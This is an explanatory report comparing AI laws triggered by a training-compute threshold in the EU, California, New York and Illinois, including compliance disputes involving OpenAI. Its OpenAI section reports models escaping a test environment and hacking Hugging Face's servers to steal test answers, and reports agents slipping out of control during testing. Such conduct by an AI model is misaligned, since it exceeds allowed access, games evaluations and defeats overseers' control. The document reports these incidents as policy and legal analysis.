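# What AI developers must do once they cross a training-compute threshold, and whether the burden is proportionate

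## Which training runs trigger obligations, and under which laws?

Several governments now impose legal duties on AI developers based on how much computation they use to train a model. The European Union passed the first major law of this kind, the AI Act, in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and Illinois in 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). These laws apply to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company above the threshold must document how it handles severe risks, disclose some of that information, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, pay for an outside audit. People disagree about whether these duties are proportionate to the risks and to the companies' resources.

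### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for a chip's speed in operations per second, and policy documents often confuse this speed with the total.

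By a standard rule of thumb, the compute needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token, and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would last about 87 days on 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

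The developer knows every number in that calculation before the run begins because it has to reserve the chips, and this is much of the appeal for legislators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, compares the quantities a law could use by when each can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before training, for its own budget. It can test for dangerous capabilities only once the model exists, and can measure how widely people use the model only after release. Early notice gives companies time to prepare, and some duties require it. For example, a developer can hardly adopt rules for handling its training data if it learns only after release that the rules applied.

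California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. As part of that review, the department must consider how far a person can tell, before training starts, whether the law will apply (*California SB 53 September 2025*, archived by AGORA, 2025).

### The regimes side by side

| Law | Training compute | Further criteria | Authorities | Dates |
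|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Above 10^23 FLOP | Model can generate language, or images or video from text | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Above 10^25 FLOP | AI Office can add models below the line and exempt models above it | AI Office | Same as above |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | In force since January 1, 2026 |
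| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Same revenue tier; some link to New York; exemption for academic research at universities | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Same revenue tier | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | In force from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

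Under the EU's AI Act, the imaginary run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP produces a systemic-risk model, the Act's term for a general-purpose model with the heaviest duties. The run triggers no duties under the three state laws, but later work on the model can change that. SB 53 counts the original training together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. If the same company uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, its total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the state duties begin. The state laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so changing the number format does not take a run out of scope.

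Neither EU figure is decisive on its own. The Commission calls 10^23 FLOP an "indicative criterion" for a general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the Commission had floated 10^22 in its working paper. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) repeats the guidelines' explanation that the final figure corresponds to a model of one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The rule of thumb gives about the same figure for a billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens. But the Act's definition also requires that the model can handle a wide range of tasks, so a model that only transcribes speech would fall outside it at any size.

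The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the regulator can also consider a model's parameter count, training data, test results and reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to risky models below the threshold. The European Commission has given providers until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

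The states have less room to adjust. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the Legislature, and its first assessment is due by January 1, 2027. New York gave its regulator direct power to make rules, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Gluck also notes that the RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas the text of SB 53 has no such territorial limit.

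South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its implementing decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds criteria about the system's technology and impact. Operators of qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and maintain a process for handling safety incidents.

### Frontier developers, large and otherwise

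All three state laws use two definitions. A frontier developer is a person, which in law includes a company, who has trained or begun training a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A company that starts a training run intending to pass that threshold is a frontier developer from the start of the run, before the model is finished.

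A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are entities that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A frontier research lab with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if its corporate group had revenue above $500 million. An independent start-up with an identical model and $400 million in revenue does not count as large until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

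Under SB 53, even smaller frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on risks from their internal use of models.

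*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), blurs this distinction by treating the revenue figure as a condition for coverage. More usefully, it cites counts from the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers from this that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which is probably too narrow. Developers seldom publish their compute, so Epoch has to estimate it from outside, while the legal test depends on what a developer has used or intends to use, including in later rounds of training. Several generations of models have also come out since May. The list is better read as a minimum, but it suggests that the EU's heavier tier covers several times as many models as the state laws do.

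### What a covered developer has to do

A developer must write a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces severe risks, and must follow it. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report under the US state laws, and send a longer, confidential model report to the AI Office under the EU's system. The EU requires it to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities, sometimes with the help of independent testers, while the state laws largely let the developer choose the tests in its own framework. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit of whether the developer complied with the law and its framework. Developers must protect model weights (the learned numbers, which are all a thief needs to copy the model) or, in the states, publish how they protect them and follow those practices. They must also notify or register with regulators and report serious incidents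 within a deadline. California and Illinois bar retaliation against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and EU whistleblower law gives similar protection. Developers can be fined for breaching most of these duties. EU providers of models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP have far fewer duties, mainly technical documentation and a copyright policy.

The AI Act states its heavier duties in broad terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, describes them in detail. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that decline, as Meta did, have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means.

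### Which harms the laws are about

The state laws deal only with catastrophe. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The size of the harm is half of the definition. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

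- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Gluck found the New York definition identical, and Illinois uses the same thresholds and essentially the same risks.

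The definition covers only harm from a single incident, so a thousand frauds of a million dollars each would not qualify, even though they add up to $1 billion. A criminal who directs an AI model step by step through an attack on a power grid is exercising human oversight, so the attack does not fit the second item on the list, however much damage it does. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

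In the EU, signatories of the Code must assess risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from loss of control, from cyber offense and from harmful manipulation. The Code sets no minimum number of casualties for these risks, and it covers cyber offense whether or not a human is directing it. The state laws have no equivalent provision on large-scale manipulation.

CSIS illustrates the gap by comparing the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion with the EU definition of a serious incident, which includes the death of one person, serious damage to the environment and violations of fundamental rights. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the state figures determine which risks a developer must assess in advance, while the EU definition determines which events it must report afterwards. SB 53 sets a lower bar for reporting, where a loss of control that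 injures one person counts as a critical safety incident. The EU list is still clearly longer, since it includes disrupted infrastructure and violated rights even when nobody is hurt.

### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute imposes comparable duties, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop the states from imposing theirs. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. Congress had just left a similar scheme out of the annual defense bill. Skadden's *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* (2025) raised doubts about whether federal agencies have the statutory authority to displace state law this way. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress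 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that none of these moves is a statute.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is the bill to watch. As introduced, it would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws contain. Under a summary Trahan published in November, federal law would instead set minimum requirements, and more protective state laws would remain in force. This second version may well have better prospects in the House because Democrats take control there in January 2027. Either version would also have to pass the Senate and be signed by the president.

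Meanwhile, the administration has turned to voluntary agreements. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, they agreed that each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord covers only the companies that signed it, regardless of how much compute they or others use to train a model.

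### Two meanings of "proportionate"

Everyone in this debate favors proportionate rules, partly because "proportionate" can mean that obligations match the risk or that they match the developer's ability to comply. Bommasani and colleagues call for both. They say obligations should be commensurate with the associated risk, and the organizations subject to them should have the resources to comply, without a burden so heavy that it curbs innovation.

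A model's risk may not match its developer's ability to pay for compliance. Suppose a company of 40 people trains a model that can give expert help with pathogens. Demanding tests and security measures would fit the risk but might bankrupt the company. Now suppose a large, established manufacturer trains a harmless model as an experiment. It could afford almost any paperwork, but most of it would be pointless. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic measures of company size because of similar cases. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small organization can build an influential and potentially risky model, and they warn that size thresholds may cover big firms from other industries that are only exploring AI.

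The state laws use training compute as a rough proxy for risk and the $500 million revenue line as a proxy for resources. Each needs its own evidence, because an estimate of what a safety framework costs to write can show whether a company can afford it, but not whether the framework prevents any harm. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators aim to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledge that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case "additional legislation may be needed."

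## Must a developer meet a safety standard, or only disclose what it does?

A legal duty can be procedural or substantive. A procedural duty requires a company to follow, document or disclose a process, whatever level of safety results. A substantive duty requires it to reach a certain level of safety, or to keep a product off the market until it does. For example, a restaurant that accurately logs the temperature of a warm refrigerator meets a procedural duty to record temperatures but breaches a substantive duty to keep its refrigerators below 5°C.

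The three US state laws mostly set procedures rather than a safety standard, but they require a large developer to write its own safety rules and follow them. The EU's AI Act does, on its face, set a safety standard, though developers decide much of what counts as safe enough. California and New York both tried stronger versions of their laws first.

| Law | Operative words | Who decides what is safe enough? | Can the law block a release? |
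|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "reasonable care" to avoid "unreasonable risk" | A court | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | No release posing "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | A court | Yes |
| California SB 53; RAISE Act as amended | "write, implement, comply with" a safety framework | The developer | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same arrangement, plus a yearly outside audit | The developer | Only if the developer's own framework does |
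| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | The developer first, then the AI Office | Yes |

### What California and New York gave up

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Before training began, the developer would also have needed to be able to stop the training run and every copy of the model under its control.

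Negligence law requires reasonable care. Courts ask what a sensible person would have done, given how likely and severe the harm was and how much precautions would have cost. Supporters of SB 1047 argued that developers already owed this duty and that the bill merely spelled it out. Opponents replied that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a technology without settled testing methods, so a company might not learn whether it had complied until a court ruled.

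Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and his main published objection was to its scope rather than its safety duties. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the focus on large models that he had criticized, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but drops the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement.

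The California Report on Frontier AI Policy came in between and put transparency and gathering evidence first. SB 53's findings endorse the report's principles. They also acknowledge that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). But findings only explain a law's purpose, and none of the duties that follow requires due care.

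New York took a similar path. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The ban covered a harm only if it was a probable consequence and the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. They also brought the law close to California's, after differences between the two bills had raised concerns about a patchwork of rules for companies operating nationwide.

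In return, New York's final law added procedural requirements. FPF notes that the original bill did not require a transparency report or disclosure of a developer's ownership, and that its "safety and security protocol" was less prescriptive than the framework in the final law. The one remaining outright ban prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, and it applies whether or not the model is safe.

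### Rules that a company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lists topics the framework must cover, including the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous models and the safeguards it then applies. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer, but the state can penalize the developer for ignoring the ones it chose.

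How much this achieves depends on how precisely companies word their promises. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until two outside laboratories have tested its safeguards. A second company promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards in light of all the evidence. The attorney general could easily show that the first company had broken its promise, but could rarely show that the second had. The law therefore puts the more careful company at greater legal risk, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language.

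A developer may also weaken its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No regulator has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. On a literal reading, the 30 days run from the change, so a developer could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the justification four weeks later.

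Two other provisions make that maneuver riskier. The transparency report is due no later than the release and must include the steps the company took to meet its framework's requirements. The company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that had quietly abandoned a safeguard would find it hard to write an honest report without revealing the change. These provisions protect the public's knowledge of what the company does, but they don't require the company to keep the safeguard.

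A developer can also change how it interprets its framework without changing the text, in which case it may have no modification to justify. Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, critics accused OpenAI of doing roughly this.

### Has OpenAI kept to its framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case a model deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without them and that California's SB 53 had made the commitment legally binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

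OpenAI had addressed the point in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The company wrote that it had recently realized its framework was "ambiguous" and could seem to require the safeguards for internal use of every model rated High in cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

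The system card contains evidence for both sides. Irregular, a security lab, tested the model on a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, and the model solved none of the challenges. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which checks activity only after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

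OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It cautiously rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it took the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording unclear. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

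A more serious case came in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of any model at the "Critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards. In interviews for Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Calvin and others argued that the models seemed to have reached that level. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and that the exploits used in this attack might not qualify.

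In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that the company had paused some internal work on it until stronger security was in place (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pledge therefore seems to have had some effect, but it is less clear that it was legally binding. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. That document defines its top tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the Critical level, but instead of promising to halt development, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

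OpenAI put its firmest commitment in a different document from the one it designated for regulators. A court might still read the two together, because OpenAI says that together they describe its practices. A misleading statement about the Preparedness Framework could also violate SB 53's separate ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk.

The Midas Project next complained about the designated document. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned none of its new risk tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as explaining how its practices match legal requirements.

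The complaint is weaker on cyber risk than on loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so readers learned roughly what they would have learned from the top tier. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, although the designated framework does and loss of control is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. OpenAI can reply that it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". Elsewhere in the document, however, it wrote without qualification that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk. If it did so for loss of control, SB 53 required it to summarize the result, and if it did not, it seems to have departed from its framework.

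California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies, misleading the public about its safeguards and testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He adds that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and cited its published technical reports and stronger safeguards.

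The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. Liability under nuisance law depends on whether someone's conduct endangers the public, regardless of what that person promised. Developers in California therefore still face a safety standard of a kind, though it comes from old, general law and courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong.

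### Europe's test of acceptable risk

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A provider that published a thorough account of a risk but did nothing to reduce it would therefore break the law. The Act does not define how much mitigation is enough.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with a procedure. First, the signatory sets criteria for acceptable risk, usually measurable tiers of model capability. It then evaluates the model, takes its safeguards into account and compares the result with the criteria, leaving a safety margin for error. Finally, it must decide "whether or not to proceed" with development, release or use (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory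 has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back.

SB 53 also requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model. Unlike SB 53, the Code attaches a consequence to a bad result. But the developer still writes the criteria, and a loose definition of "acceptable" would allow almost any model to pass.

OpenAI's framework, which doubles as the public summary of its EU framework, shows how much discretion this leaves developers. It defines three tiers each for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. A model in the second biological tier, for example, can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Reaching a tier does not by itself prohibit a release, because OpenAI weighs the tier against its safeguards. OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached a tier partly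 through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the Code names. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and prefers to monitor the model after release. The confidential version that goes to the AI Office may be more specific.

The AI Office can also disagree with a developer's criteria. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Because the duty to mitigate risks comes from Article 55 and not from the Code, the AI Office could conclude that a provider followed its own criteria perfectly and still failed to mitigate a risk. No state regulator in the US can reach that conclusion under the frontier AI laws. In practice, the strength of the European duty will depend on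 whether the AI Office is willing to reject a developer's criteria and has the expertise to defend that decision.

### Flexibility and self-grading

The best argument for letting developers write the rules is that nobody else yet knows what the rules should be. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasoning, and legislators can use these disclosures to write better laws. The California Report first set out this approach.

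A substantive standard also needs a way to measure whether a model meets it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI policy blueprint, argues that neither the methods needed to evaluate severe risks nor certified assessors exist yet. A regulator who had to decide today which models to approve might block safe ones or approve dangerous ones.

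But a developer that declares its own model's risk acceptable relies on the same immature methods, and it makes money from the release. Immature science is a good reason to avoid rigid numerical standards, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide. Johnston told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They describe SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Without that capacity, the state mostly has to trust developers.

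Some critics want the government to decide whether a model can be released. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting of whether frontier models are safe to release, and cites the long history of US regulation of products that affect health and safety. This would go further than SB 1047, which left the first judgment to the developer. It would also face the problem of how to measure whether a model is safe.

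*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is more modest. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but the frameworks would have to meet federal standards, and the government would examine the companies. The government would use findings from examiners and accredited private verifiers to update the standards. This keeps most of the flexibility that the Carnegie report values but prevents developers from adopting a framework that promises almost nothing.

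OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, has asked for a narrower change. In August 2026, it urged California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a technology executive who suspects that such rules would also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. The rules would still be procedural, since a company could monitor a dangerous model diligently and release it anyway, but every developer would have to include them in its framework.

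## What must be published, and what may be redacted?

Outsiders can judge a developer's safety rules only if they can read them. Under the US state laws, the public can read a large developer's safety framework and transparency reports. Under the EU's Code, developers send the full documents to the AI Office in confidence, and the public may get a summary.

### The ten subjects of a framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it approaches ten matters. The table groups them and lists the matching parts of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

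| Group | What SB 53 requires the developer to describe | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reducing risk | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for three kinds of risk |
| | Safeguards based on the assessments | Measures tailored to the model, with no list for each tier |
| | Review before release or extensive internal use | Written justification, informed by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
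| | Risks from internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases" |
| Outside input | Use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards | "May solicit" input from experts |
| | National, international and industry standards | Names an ISO standard and a US government framework, among others |
| Security and incidents | Protection of unreleased model weights | Encryption, monitoring, approval by several people |
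| | Response to critical safety incidents | Outline of a separate response plan |
| Governance | Internal practices that ensure the rules are carried out | Legal and compliance reviews; board oversight in the EU |
| | Updates to the framework, and when a modified model needs a new report | Yearly assessment and a changelog; no specific test for California |

OpenAI touches on all ten matters, but some of its answers are too vague to check. A company that says it "may solicit" expert input keeps its word whether or not it consults anyone, and a reader cannot tell which internal models fall under "in some cases". SB 53 does not specify how much detail is enough, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists this among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

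METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, writes that New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than California's SB 53. Gluck finds the required topics identical, with one difference in wording: developers must describe how they "handle" each matter in New York and how they "approach" it in California. Gluck thinks "handle" suggests, at most, that developers should describe what they actually do. That is weak support for METR's reading, but New York's Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to require more detail.

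### A report with every release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven items:

- its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
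- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

None of these items describes how dangerous the model is. Under the statute, only large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* extends the requirement for risk summaries to all frontier developers, which the statute does not. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model that helps people make pathogens and publish a complete report without mentioning that risk, as long as it made no misleading statement about it.

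A developer can put all of this in a system card, so the law adds little paperwork for labs that were already publishing good ones.

The required summaries can be brief. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators dropped requirements to disclose testing details when they pared SB 1047 down to SB 53. A developer can report that a model stayed below a threshold without publishing the test questions, the scores or how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

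The duty to publish also depends on whether the developer releases the model to outsiders. A lab can use a new model internally for months, even to build its successor, without publishing a report on it, though large developers must send California confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose information about such models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Some of this would suit public system cards, and some private reports to regulators.

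### How a developer redacts a document

Suppose a company's draft report describes how testers got a model to explain a step in making a nerve agent. Under SB 53, as archived by AGORA, the company would handle the passage in this order:

1. It identifies a permitted ground. The company may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Here the ground is public safety.
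2. It marks the gap. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, for example by stating that the company removed two paragraphs on test methods because they could help someone make a weapon. The company can make this notice vaguer if a full one would give away the secret.
3. It keeps the full text for five years.

Developers don't need official approval to redact. SB 53 gives no agency routine access to the full text, and readers have no procedure for challenging a redaction. The attorney general could sue a large developer and argue that a redaction was not "necessary", and the unredacted text the developer has kept would be the obvious evidence. But the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem from a document that omits the relevant passage.

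New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, required developers to give state officials unredacted safety protocols on request, according to *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a guide by the law firm ZwillGen. Gluck describes the final law's framework provisions as largely identical to California's, which do not include this requirement. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to see whatever they reasonably need, although developers may redact the audit reports before publishing them.

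ZwillGen warns companies against redacting so much that their disclosures lose their value. But the redaction rules apply only to text that a developer removes from a document. A company can keep secrets more easily by writing in general terms from the start, because it then has no redactions to justify. OpenAI's framework contains no redaction notice, yet it omits the scores that would place a model in each tier. A heavily redacted document can be more informative than an unredacted one, because its readers at least learn what kind of information is missing.

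### What the AI Office receives

The EU's system gives the regulator much more information. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a signatory to give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, and the signatory may redact it only where national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

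A full model report includes:

- the model's architecture in outline, and how the company trained it;
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail;
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safeguards, including their limitations, and the security measures;
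- the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are particularly useful because they help the AI Office see whether a model really failed a test or whether, for instance, a formatting error spoiled its answers. If the company chose the samples itself, it could pick five flattering answers. California's public summaries give readers no comparable check.

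Signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the original argument that the model is safe, they must reassess the risks and update the report. They also keep detailed technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information.

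The public is entitled to less, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as one they have already assessed. The Code does not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so the company presumably decides first. Californians therefore have a firmer right to a published account than the EU public does, though that account is short. The EU's regulator receives a longer account, which it can test.

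### What companies have published

Companies published fuller frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with doing so, but finds that the documents sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. An earlier study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Both studies assess frameworks at a single point in time, so they provide little evidence of whether companies later drop their commitments.

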